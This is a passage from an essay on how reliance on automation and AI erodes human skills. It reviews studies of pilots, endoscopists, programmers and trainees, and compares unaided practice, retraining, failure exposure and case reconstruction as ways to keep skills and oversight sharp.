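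A programmer can make the same mistake by typing every line by hand but following a plan written by an AI. This practices typing and syntax, and perhaps some debugging, but not design. To maintain a skill, people have to practice with the part of the system that normally performs it switched off. Leaving the rest on does not always make the exercise easier. After breaking off a landing, the pilots missed 12 of 32 speed targets when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 with all the automation off.

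Casner and colleagues tested only 16 volunteer pilots. They had no scores from before the pilots began using automation, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. They found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. This may mean that people can keep a skill by mentally following what the computer does, as cockpit procedures require, or that easily distracted pilots do worse on any test. Casner's team suggests that pilots practice the mental skills more or monitor the automation more actively, but doubts that people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

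The researchers also warn that the pilots had learned to fly by hand very thoroughly before they used much automation, and that people who train with less manual flying may not retain even that skill. This matters for never-skilling because many newcomers to office work will have used AI from the start. Office work also consists mostly of the mental skills that declined in the pilots, so the reassuring half of the result is unlikely to apply to these newcomers.

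### Recent practice and total experience

For manual flying, recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. They compared captains and first officers on short-haul and long-haul routes. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than time since flight school or total hours flown.

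An earlier experiment shows how large the difference can be. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains averaged about 15,000 flight hours but only 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, while the first officers averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. When the researchers disabled the autopilot before landing, seven captains and two first officers strayed beyond the limits that pilots must stay within to keep their licenses.

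Both groups had four simulator sessions a year, so those sessions were not enough to keep all the captains within the limits. But the captains' last two sessions had concentrated on decision-making, while the first officers had practiced manual flying. The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. The 2016 study, which included both ranks on both kinds of route, is better evidence that practice matters, although nobody assigned its pilots different amounts of practice. Both studies measured how precisely people control an aircraft, so they do not show that recent practice also preserves diagnostic skill.

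Pilots may not notice that they need practice. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen tested 30 airline pilots on five basic maneuvers without automation. On average, they performed below the standard for an airline license, and Haslbeck and colleagues report that the pilots had overrated themselves. Employers who make unaided practice voluntary may therefore miss some of the people who need it most.

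### The advice to fly by hand

Regulators have recommended regular unaided work for more than a decade. In the 2013 safety alert *Manual Flight Operations*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to promote manual flying "when appropriate" because it had found more manual handling errors in its flight data. According to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*, the FAA warned that constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly when something goes wrong, and wanted pilots to fly manually on regular flights as well as in training.

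*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the FAA's handling of cockpit automation by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, found that the agency was not in a good position to determine how often airline pilots flew manually. Three years after issuing its advice, the FAA could not tell whether pilots were following it or whether it was working. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring by pilots, according to PBS's news report on the audit.

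The FAA repeated its recommendation in 2017. It told airlines to encourage manual flying and to have crews weigh the risks when choosing the moment for it, as Werfelman (2017) reports in *Maintaining Manual Skills*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency revised its own bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), but its recommendations are still not mandatory. (Separate rules set legal minimums for recent practice, such as a number of landings.)

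Gan and Gan reviewed this history along with the studies of pilots and colonoscopy. They conclude that none of it isolates the effect of the amount of practice on how well people later detect errors unaided. An employer that introduces AI-free days can avoid the FAA's difficulty by recording who did which cases unaided and scoring a sample of those cases.

### Alternating aided and unaided work

Experiments with AI have begun to vary how much people work on their own. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 adults solved logic puzzles in which five clues determined the order of six objects. Everyone worked without help at the beginning and end. For 20 minutes in between, two groups could ask a simulated AI for the correct position of one object, chosen at random, while a third group had no AI. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each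 request deducted 0.1 points in one AI group and 0.18 in the other.

People asked for help more often when it was cheap, 6.7 times on average compared with 3.3. All three groups improved, but those with cheap help appeared to improve least:

| Group | Gain in correct placements per minute | Time per puzzle at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive help | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
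| Cheap help | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

The evidence for a smaller gain is weak. Wu and colleagues used a lenient statistical test, and neither the difference between cheap help and no AI nor the difference in the number of requests would have passed the usual one. The three groups were about equally accurate at the end, so any loss was in speed. There is stronger evidence that the cheap-help group was slower in the final phase.

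The experiment measured skill as well as reliance, because everyone solved puzzles unaided before and after. But it lasted about an hour and did not test a schedule of aided and unaided work. The AI was also always right, so participants never had to catch errors.

Wu and colleagues also looked at how long people worked on a puzzle before asking for help. Those who spent more of the 20 minutes working alone improved more, while the number of requests made no difference after allowing for initial ability. An extra minute alone was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. Participants chose when to ask, so this is only a correlation. If the effect is real, people may not need whole days without AI, as long as they make a serious attempt before consulting it.

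The colonoscopy study by Budzyń's team, at four centers in Poland, incidentally tested something closer to a quota of unaided work. After the centers introduced AI, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, The Hospitalist reported. In the three months after the change, the doctors worked unaided in almost half of their 1,382 cases, far more than most employers would accept, but their detection rate in those cases still fell.

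A quota may still be useful, because the study had no group that always used AI, and such a group might have declined further. The fall may also have had other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, so the doctors may have been busier.

Pedersen and colleagues, whose Norwegian trial found no loss after the AI was removed, note that the Polish doctors did their unaided cases during the same months as their aided ones, while the Norwegian doctors did theirs after they had stopped using the AI. The Polish decline may therefore have been temporary. A separate study they cite found that people's eyes move less across the screen when AI marks the polyps, and doctors might carry this habit into the next unaided case. If so, several AI-free weeks in a row might work better than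 single unaided cases scattered among aided ones, but neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study compared the two.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors did not get worse at colonoscopies done without AI in the three years after a clinic introduced it, and those who already found many growths improved. Pedersen's team note that doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI.

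### When newcomers should get the AI

The case for an entry threshold rests on the evidence for never-skilling, but that evidence does not show how many unaided cases a newcomer needs. In December 2025 the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published its recommendations for training doctors to use AI, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues. Of the experts who voted, 93% agreed that doctors need basic competence in standard procedures before they use AI, but the society declined to recommend when trainees should start using it because there was too little evidence. It advised clinics to monitor detection rates before, during and after they introduce AI, and suggested that a period without AI might be needed to see its effect on doctors' own ability.

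A strict threshold could also keep newcomers from AI that teaches well. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practiced robot-assisted stitching of kidney wounds on a training model. One group could see the path an expert's instruments would take. That group also did better in three sessions without the guidance, and at the final assessment it was ahead on six key measures. Trainees still had to make the movements this AI showed them, whereas a chatbot can give a finished answer. A threshold therefore makes more sense for AI that does the task than for AI that coaches.

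Other advice on keeping skills rests on opinion or on studies that did not test it. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* is a survey of lung specialists' views on the risk of deskilling and ways to reduce it. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and academic staff repeatedly over six months, with 21 to 36 respondents each time. They propose a framework that includes continued skill development, but they did not test it and had no comparison group. None of this work shows whether one AI-free day a month is enough, so an employer has to choose a schedule, test people's unaided performance after some months and adjust the schedule.

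### Easy cases, rare errors and worse service

Unaided practice can easily end up limited to simple cases. The business aviation association NBAA (2013) summarized the FAA's first alert as advice to hand-fly in "low-workload conditions," including parts of cruise flight. This protects passengers, but a pilot who hand-flies only in those conditions gets little practice for handling conflicting instrument readings close to the ground.

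Office workers can avoid difficulty by filling a quota with routine cases or putting off a hard one until the AI-free day is over. At AccComp, Amy and Mary could already handle standard depreciation, so preparing a hundred standard schedules would have met any quota but taught them almost nothing. Assigning unaided cases at random, as the Polish centers did, prevents people from choosing the easy ones. If most of the work is routine, though, most of a random sample will be too, so the employer has to reserve part of the quota for difficult cases.

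Even a fair sample contains few rare errors. If an error occurs in one case in 1,000 and each employee handles 50 cases a year unaided, an employee has about a 5% chance of encountering it in a year. Over ten years the chance is only 39%, so most employees would never see the error during practice. Those who did might miss it and never find out, because in real work nobody knows the right answer in advance.

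Practicing a few known faults may not solve this. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the other pilots on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suspect such training covers a few familiar failures and does not teach a general way to handle unfamiliar ones. But with so few pilots, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

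Some errors will never come up in unaided work because only the AI makes them. An accountant who prepares a report by hand will not invent a plausible tax rule, as a chatbot might. Working unaided does let people practice fixing their own mistakes, as the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did, and it can maintain the knowledge a reviewer needs to judge an answer. But reviewers also need practice on faulty AI output, which planted errors, simulators and finished cases with known answers can provide.

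The hardest objection to answer is that practice without the AI may harm the people the work is meant to serve. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in more patients while they had the AI. If the AI was the reason, switching it off for 100 of their patients would mean they found a polyp of at least 5 mm in about eight fewer of them. The AI made no significant difference for the experienced doctors, so practice without it would apparently have done their patients little harm. Unaided practice is therefore most harmful to patients when beginners do it, although beginners also have the most to learn.

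Working without the AI will reduce output more as AI improves. In Singh and colleagues' model, giving more of the work to someone who performs worse than the AI always lowers current output, and the loss grows with the gap between them. An employer can limit the harm by reserving unaided work for cases where a mistake does little damage or is easy to reverse, but these are often easy cases that teach little. A better option in an office is to let people finish the work unaided and then run the AI on it before it goes to the client. The client still benefits from the AI, and the employee finds out what they missed, at least where the AI is right.

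A doctor cannot do this so easily, because if the AI found a polyp afterwards, removing it could require a second procedure. In a training study that Mori and colleagues cite, trainees worked in pairs with experts, doing two examinations back to back. A second examination by an expert protects the patient from a beginner's oversights, but it takes the expert's time and lengthens the procedure.

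## Retraining and simulation

Retraining means teaching or refreshing a skill outside production, where mistakes don't harm clients or patients. The trainer picks the cases, so they can include the rare errors that reviewers most need to recognize but seldom see when practicing on real cases. Retraining can take place in a classroom, on paper or in a simulator, which imitates the equipment and events of a job closely enough for people to respond as they would at work.

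A course on how to use AI does not count as retraining here, because it may not improve the underlying skill. A course on AccComp's depreciation software could have shown Amy and Mary where to enter a machine's price without teaching them why tax depreciation differs from accounting depreciation. Many people have not had even that kind of course. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of medical trainees in which 97.1% reported no formal instruction in AI, while 85.5% already used it for clinical decisions, writing and research. More than a third of those who knew the tools well had little confidence, which suggests that using AI does not by itself teach people to judge its output.

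Tsim and colleagues want learners to decide, before they open the AI, whether to give it the task, work with it or ask a human expert. To do this, learners must judge their own ability accurately. In a study the paper cites, 95–98% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had questioned and examined simulated patients. A course on when to use AI will probably do the least for people who lack the skill, because they cannot tell which tasks are beyond them.

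### How fast skills fade

To decide how often to refresh a skill, an employer needs to know how long it lasts without use. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies in which people learned a task, stopped practicing and took a test later. It measured skill loss as the drop in average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

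The loss averaged 0.95 standard deviations. For breaks of more than a year, it was 1.4 according to the summary and 1.27 according to the detailed results. By either figure, the average person scored lower than about nine in ten people had right after training. But only three of the 178 results covered breaks that long.

People lost more skill at cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, than at physical ones (1.15 versus 0.75 standard deviations). They also lost more accuracy than speed (1.00 versus 0.32). Checking someone else's work is a cognitive task that depends on accuracy, so oversight may be among the skills that fade fastest.

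These figures do not give a rate of decay. The average loss was 1.01 standard deviations after breaks of one to seven days but 0.65 after one to three months, presumably because researchers used different tasks for short and long breaks. About 88% of the results came from laboratories. Arthur and colleagues also left out studies in which people rehearsed the task in their heads during the break. Someone who reads AI-written reports every day gets a little rehearsal of that kind and may lose skill more slowly. The analysis did not focus on perceptual skills, so it is a poor guide to how fast doctors lose the ability to spot a polyp on a screen.

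Losses may be smaller after workplace training. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results, found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the break.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on far more data (1,344 results from 457 reports) and does estimate a rate of decay. People who stopped practicing lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. An annual refresher would therefore come more than five months after people had lost half of their gain in accuracy. But this analysis covered skills that involve movement, and purely mental skills may fade at a different rate.

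*Competence retention in safety-critical professions* (Vlasblom et al., 2020) reviews 40 studies of jobs in which mistakes endanger lives, 39 from medicine and one from aviation. Skill retention depended on the quality of the initial training, practice or refreshers, personal factors and the complexity of the task. Novices who did not practice after training lost the skill faster than those who did. Vlasblom and colleagues call for more research on the best interval between refreshers, especially for complex skills outside medicine, so an accounting firm has no ready-made interval to follow.

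### Relearning a skill and learning it for the first time

People usually relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described this effect, called savings, in 1885. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, explain it with Robert Bjork's "new theory of disuse", which holds that learned skills stay in memory but people lose access to them. Newer information and routines compete with old ones, and whatever people recall frequently becomes easier to recall, while the rest becomes harder. At AccComp, Sue spent seven years entering data into the software. By this account, that routine made her earlier one harder to recall, and a refresher would only have had to restore her access to it.

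Amy and Mary had no earlier knowledge for the same refresher to restore, and it might have left them confused or convinced that they now knew the subject. Job titles and years of service do not reliably show who needs a refresher and who needs a full course. An employer could give everyone a short refresher, test them on new cases and enroll those who barely improved in a full course.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, expect skills lost through AI to return as quickly as other disused skills, though they have not tested this. Even fast relearning takes time, and they point out that in aviation or medicine this delay can itself be the failure, because the person lacks the skill when the job requires it.

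To teach people skills they never had, medicine has tried combining simulators with deliberate practice. The learner repeats a well-defined task, receives feedback on each attempt and continues until they reach a set standard. A meta-analysis by McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues (2011), *Does Simulation-based Medical Education with Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results*, compared this training with traditional clinical education. Gan and Gan summarize the result as an advantage for simulation in specific skills.

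This is encouraging for never-skilling, because the trainees were acquiring skills, not just refreshing them. But they had both a simulator and structured practice with feedback, which ordinary work often lacks, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. If much of the benefit came from the structure, an office could get it without elaborate equipment by giving newcomers cases of increasing difficulty and promptly correcting their work on each.

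### Which refreshers work

Frank and Kluge compared refreshers in three experiments with 80 engineering students each. The students learned to start up a simulated wastewater plant within three or four minutes by opening valves and switching on heaters in the right order. The first experiment used a fixed sequence of 13 steps. In the second, the last steps depended on temperatures in the plant. In the third, students had to carry out two sequences in parallel.

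Everyone trained for two hours in the first week. In the second week, the researchers divided them into four groups:

- The practice group started the plant four times with the manual at hand.
- The skill-test group started it once, without help, after reading that a town's water supply depended on them.
- The written-rehearsal group never touched the plant. They put steps in order, filled in gaps, looked for errors in a start-up sequence and marked their own answers.
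- The control group had no refresher.

In the third week, all of them started the plant without help. The table shows their mistakes as a percentage of all possible mistakes. At the end of the first training, the group averages had been between 11% and 27%.

| Task | Practice | Skill test | Written rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Steps depend on conditions | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
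| Two parallel sequences | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

Across the three experiments, students who had a refresher made fewer mistakes than those who didn't, and practice worked better than a skill test. The skill test and written rehearsal did not differ significantly. In the second experiment, taken alone, the three refreshers together were not significantly better than no refresher.

The practice group's advantage may come from the amount of practice, since it started the plant four times and the skill-test group only once. Frank and Kluge suggest that a skill test might still be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, but they also report that both sessions lasted about 30 minutes.

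Even practice did not bring everyone back to their earlier level. In the experiment with parallel sequences, the practice group's average output fell from 435 liters at the end of training to 294 in the final test. The average for the group without a refresher fell from 490 liters to 44. These drops look larger than they were, because the researchers compared each student's best of four attempts after training with their first attempt two weeks later.

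The students also had to check the level of one tank every 50 seconds, which is the closest the experiments come to oversight. In all three experiments, the written-rehearsal group checked the tank less often than the control group, which had no refresher, and the practice group checked it more often. The written exercises had covered the steps of the start-up but not monitoring something else at the same time. A refresher for reviewers should therefore include the distractions and competing tasks of their real work.

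The participants were beginners who followed a set procedure over a few weeks, so the results may not hold for experienced staff or for work that requires judgment. The results are still somewhat relevant to offices, since skipping a step in a routine is similar to the kind of error that went unnoticed at AccComp.

Studies of industrial workers also suggest that refresher training helps. Klostermann, Conein and colleagues reviewed research on skill decay in highly automated, high-risk industries. According to a summary by Ruhr University Bochum (2022), even simple refreshers such as watching a video can help, but less experienced employees benefit more from hands-on exercises than from going over the material mentally. In *What should I do now?*, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) gave 24 trainee chemical technicians a virtual-reality refresher on emergencies and reported fewer errors and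 faster responses. With so few trainees, the size of that benefit is uncertain.

### Practice with an aid that fails

Retraining in the task itself does little for people like John, AccComp's team leader, who have the skill but defer to the software. Trainers can address this by letting people experience the software's mistakes before they rely on it at work.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from earlier studies that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners. Experiments by Manzey's group in Berlin suggest that training can reduce the bias, but only for the kinds of failure that people have experienced.

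The participants in these experiments, mostly engineering students, supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, identified the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Overlooking a fault because the aid had not raised the alarm was an omission error, and following a wrong diagnosis was a commission error.

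Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some trainees to wrong diagnoses from an automated aid and told the others only that it might fail. Those who had experienced the failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Still, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants followed the aid when it eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. A 2006 analysis of this kind of training found that experiencing wrong diagnoses had not made people watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

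In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested the opposite case, an aid that missed faults during training. They analyzed the results of 23 students who had spent a session learning to diagnose faults by hand and had been told to cross-check the aid. For about half of them, the aid missed two of ten faults in training. Everyone then worked with it for 100 minutes, during which it missed two faults and finally misdiagnosed one.

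Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked the first fault the system missed, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. For the second, the rates were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from a single failure what the others had learned in training. In an office, an overlooked error may go undiscovered for months, so reviewers cannot count on learning this way.

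Having seen the aid miss faults did not help students reject its wrong diagnosis. Overall, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who had seen the misses evidently learned to distrust one function of the aid without becoming more careful about the other. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training has to include failures of every main function. For an AI that drafts contracts, that would mean practice with missing clauses as well as wrong ones.

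In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied how 88 students responded to wrong diagnoses from an automated aid. All the students had first passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, after either five or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave all the students a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not received the earlier wrong diagnosis followed it (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%).

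Most of the students checked nearly everything. Among those who worked with the aid longest, students who had seen it fail checked 97.4% of the relevant data before accepting a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. This difference lasted for the whole two-hour session, although trust in the aid gradually recovered after the first failure. The experiment did not test whether people would still check as carefully a month later. Since trust recovers while an aid works well, employers should probably repeat such training.

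More checking does not always lead to better decisions. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, five had looked at all the data they needed to reject it, but four of those five seemed not to have taken it in. In a computer log, they would have looked like careful reviewers. Trainers should therefore ask people to explain what the evidence showed, as well as count their hits and false alarms.

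These experiments used older automation. Generative AI can also produce arguments for its wrong answers, which may make them harder to reject. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students who read misleading AI explanations made worse diagnoses than students who read none. The misled students' confidence also stopped tracking whether they were right. Training for people who review generative AI output should therefore include wrong answers with persuasive explanations and require trainees to find the flaw in the reasoning.

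In a study by Garbayo and colleagues, 80 student teams diagnosed simulated patients. Faculty rated their accuracy at between 23% and 74%, while the students' confidence ranged from 71% to 86%. Discussing the case as a team narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but did not close it. This suggests that reviewers need a trainer or an answer key to correct them, because discussion among equally overconfident colleagues is not enough, though the students were judging their own diagnoses rather than an AI's.

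### From the training room to the job

Retraining is only useful if people can apply it at work. Arthur and colleagues found that performance fell by 0.94 standard deviations when people were later tested under the same conditions as in training, and by 2.07 when the conditions differed. This was the largest difference they found, but only four results came from tests under different conditions. They advise trainers to match the job's equipment and setting as closely as possible in the ways that affect how people do the task.

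Training can even make people worse at the real job, which psychologists call negative transfer. *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety‐Critical Professions*, an interview study with training experts that focuses on aviation, notes that research on the effect is scarce and often done in artificial settings. Training for reviewers might cause it by including too high a proportion of errors. If half of the practice cases are faulty, trainees learn to expect errors and may search less persistently at work, where perhaps one case in 100 is faulty. Matching that rate in training would be impractical, since trainees would have to read 5,000 cases to see 50 errors. A trainer could instead use many faulty cases to teach people to recognize errors, then plant occasional errors in their everyday work to check whether they still catch them.

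Simulations can reproduce equipment more easily than the variety of cases people meet at work. Casner's results with pilots suggested that rehearsing a few familiar faults may not prepare people for others. Gan and Gan accept that simulations and exercises can replace routine work for maintaining skill, but say that organizations must check, task by task, whether the exercises cover the range of cases people meet on the job. An accounting firm could list the kinds of assets, tax rules and errors in its files from the past few years and compare the list with its training cases.

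Someone who does a task well may still be bad at reviewing it. Gan and Gan distinguish execution (producing a first version) from evaluation (judging whether it is correct and fit for use). In Reichenbach's Berlin study, the students had all shown that they could diagnose faults by hand, yet a fifth of those who had not seen the aid fail accepted its wrong diagnosis. Doing the task probably still helps people review it, because a reviewer who cannot interpret a tank level has no basis for rejecting a diagnosis. People may also get better at finding errors by fixing their own, as Shen and Tamkin suggested about programmers.

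Reviewers therefore need practice in both. At AccComp, a trainer could have had the accountants prepare some depreciation schedules by hand and then review others that the software had produced. Most would have been correct, but some would have lacked the entry for the difference between book and tax depreciation, and others would have used the wrong method. The trainer would have discussed each missed error and false alarm with the accountants, then tested them on new schedules some months later.

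Firms will need to update training cases for AI-assisted work often. AccComp's software followed fixed rules, so a good set of exercises could have lasted for years. A new version of a generative AI may stop making the mistakes in last year's exercises and start making others. A firm's recent files are a cheaper source of up-to-date cases than a simulator that somebody has to keep rebuilding.

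## Reconstructing finished cases without the AI's answer

In a case reconstruction, people rework a finished case from its original materials, without the AI's answer, and compare their result with the organization's decision. The facts are real, but the participants' mistakes don't affect the client.

A reconstruction might go as follows:

1. A facilitator chooses a closed case whose true outcome somebody has since established.
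2. The facilitator takes out the AI's output, the final decision and everything the organization learned only later.
3. Participants work from what remains, such as photographs, invoices or system logs, with the AI switched off.
4. They write down their judgment, their reasons and how confident they are.
5. The facilitator reveals the AI's answer and then the outcome.
6. Participants record where their reasoning first parted from the AI's, which line the evidence supported, and what a reviewer could have noticed in the AI's answer.

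In an invented example, an insurer received a claim for a kitchen floor ruined by a leaking pipe. The policy covered sudden leaks but not slow ones. The AI's summary gave a burst pipe as the cause and recommended paying €9,000, and a claims handler approved it. Months later, a surveyor found that the pipe had been leaking for at least a year.

A second handler gets the claim form, the policy, the plumber's invoice and the photographs, but neither the AI's summary nor the surveyor's report. The plumber wrote "burst pipe" on the invoice, but one photograph shows rot under the floorboards, which a leak of a few days could not have caused. The handler writes, "Probably a slow leak, 70% sure, inspect before paying." The handler then reads the AI's summary, which quotes the invoice and omits the photograph. Their reasoning therefore differed on the cause of the leak, before either had to interpret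 the policy. The handler now knows to check the cause given in a summary against the photographs.

The exercise would also have been useful if the handler had blamed a burst pipe. The written reasons would have shown whether the handler had overlooked the rot and needed to search more carefully, or had seen it without knowing what it meant and needed to learn about water damage. Without the surveyor's finding, though, agreement between the handler and the AI would have proved little, because the same invoice could have misled both.

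At AccComp, the accounting firm, this exercise might have helped John, the team leader who did not question the software. Working from a client's purchase records, he could have found that the software's report lacked an entry he would have made himself. In the Berlin experiments, people who had seen an automated aid fail checked it more carefully, at least for that kind of failure. Amy and Mary would have needed training first, and then an expert to review their answers.

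### Explanations, audits and simulations

Reading the AI's explanation of a closed case is much quicker than reconstructing it, but the reader sees the conclusion before forming one. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a program's result. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations made no difference overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgments than good ones, and made programmers more confident than no explanation did. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced this material, so current models would presumably write fewer poor explanations.

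An audit checks whether someone did the job properly, and the result can count against them. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) warns that people who fear punishment become defensive and share less information. An employer who wants honest notes from a reconstruction should therefore keep those notes out of performance reviews.

A blameless review may do little to improve anyone's skill. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes such reviews for failures involving clinical AI, modeled on the conferences where surgeons discuss cases that went badly. One of its five illustrative cases concerns methotrexate, a drug that can be dangerous if a patient takes a weekly dose every day. The AI based its recommendation on a pill bottle from outside the clinic and the patient's report of daily use. The proposed remedies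 include an automatic check of dosing frequency and a pharmacist's review of risky refills. These may prevent similar errors, but they don't show whether the clinician could have caught this one. In a reconstruction, clinicians would receive the same medication history without the AI's recommendation and decide on the refill themselves.

Mui and colleagues recommend saving the prompt, the output, the AI's version, the user's role and details of what the user saw on the screen. These records are useful for reconstructions too. An organization that saves only the final decision may never recover the AI's answer, because the vendor may have updated the system since. The framework is largely untested. Two of its four authors classified the five cases, and they agreed on all of them.

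Trainers can repeat simulations at will and include failures that have never happened. A reconstruction is limited to past events and the records somebody kept. But real files contain the ambiguities of the original case, and unlike invented facts, they can be used to teach people about a particular client or system.

### Why working out an answer may teach more than reading one

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people remember material better after recalling it than after rereading it (the testing effect), and better when they produce it than when they only read it (the generation effect). Committing to an answer also exposes gaps in understanding that reading can hide, because someone who reads a sound answer may believe they would have reached it alone.

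*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes an experiment that shows a similar advantage for people who wrote code themselves. The 35 participants, who included students and professional developers, wrote one short program on their own, wrote another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and asked participants to find them. Participants did not know in advance that they would be tested.

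| Program | Planted errors found | Estimated time per error | Share of markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 2.4% |
| Written with AI | 80% | 41.6 seconds | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | 12.7% |

The difference in time between the first two rows was only just statistically significant. The extra understanding also took longer to gain, since participants needed about 25 minutes to write a program alone and 15 with the AI. They said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own program, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted one. Five also said that mistakes they had made while programming showed them where to look.

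Much of the advantage therefore came from knowing that particular program. That knowledge is useful to a team that has lost track of its own software, but it may not help anyone find errors in the next program. The test also took place in the same session as the programming, so it does not show how long the advantage lasts.

People who use AI may gain some of this understanding by working actively on its output. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of programmers using the AI assistant GitHub Copilot, found that those who understood the code better had more often gone back to inspect and revise it. This is only a correlation, and people who understand code may find it easier to revise.

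### The nearest evidence

No trial appears to have tested case reconstruction in AI-assisted work. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, finds that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom. Meng's economic model includes "first-principles reconstruction" among the ways to repay the debt, but only as an assumption.

The closest well-studied practice is the debrief, or after-action review, which the US Army developed for training. Participants discuss what they expected to happen, what did happen, why, and what to do differently. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined the results of 46 samples, covering 2,136 people or teams. Performance was 0.67 standard deviations higher with debriefs than without, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. At 0.67, the average participant with a debrief did better than about 75% of those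 without one. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a "25% improvement", meaning a rise of 25 percentile points from the 50th percentile, not a 25% reduction in mistakes.

The debriefs averaged about 18 minutes. Those with a facilitator had an effect of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for those without, but only two samples had no facilitator. Forty of the 46 samples came from simulations, and the six from real settings showed an effect of 0.56. The studies measured performance with game scores, simulator reports, hospital records and ratings, and many did not assign participants at random.

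A later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur (2021) covered 61 studies and found a larger average effect, 0.79. That average includes attitudes and knowledge as well as task performance, so the two figures do not measure the same thing. According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, Keiser and Arthur found that reviews generally work better with objective records of the event, and that individual reviews work better when an expert in the subject leads them. Most of the rigorous studies took place in training. An appraisal by Australian Catholic University (ACU) rated the first meta-analysis as modest in quality and the second as lower, partly because the second did not analyze how much results varied between studies.

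These results support discussing a specific case with good records and an expert present. They provide little evidence about whether hiding the AI's answer helps, because people in a debrief usually discuss something they have just done themselves. A reconstruction also takes longer, since participants have to do the work again before discussing it.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that applied an after-action review to an AI's decisions. People who knew strategy games looked for faults in an AI that played a version of StarCraft II. For each decision they assessed, one group followed a set procedure of reviewing what should have happened, identifying what did happen, explaining why, and writing down the lesson. On average, this group was almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, and also located faults more precisely.

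Both groups could see a full explanation of the AI's reasoning, so the procedure made the difference. That supports the comparison stage of a reconstruction. But the participants never had to make the AI's decisions themselves, and Khanna and colleagues measured how many faults participants found while using the procedure, not how well they would do later without it.

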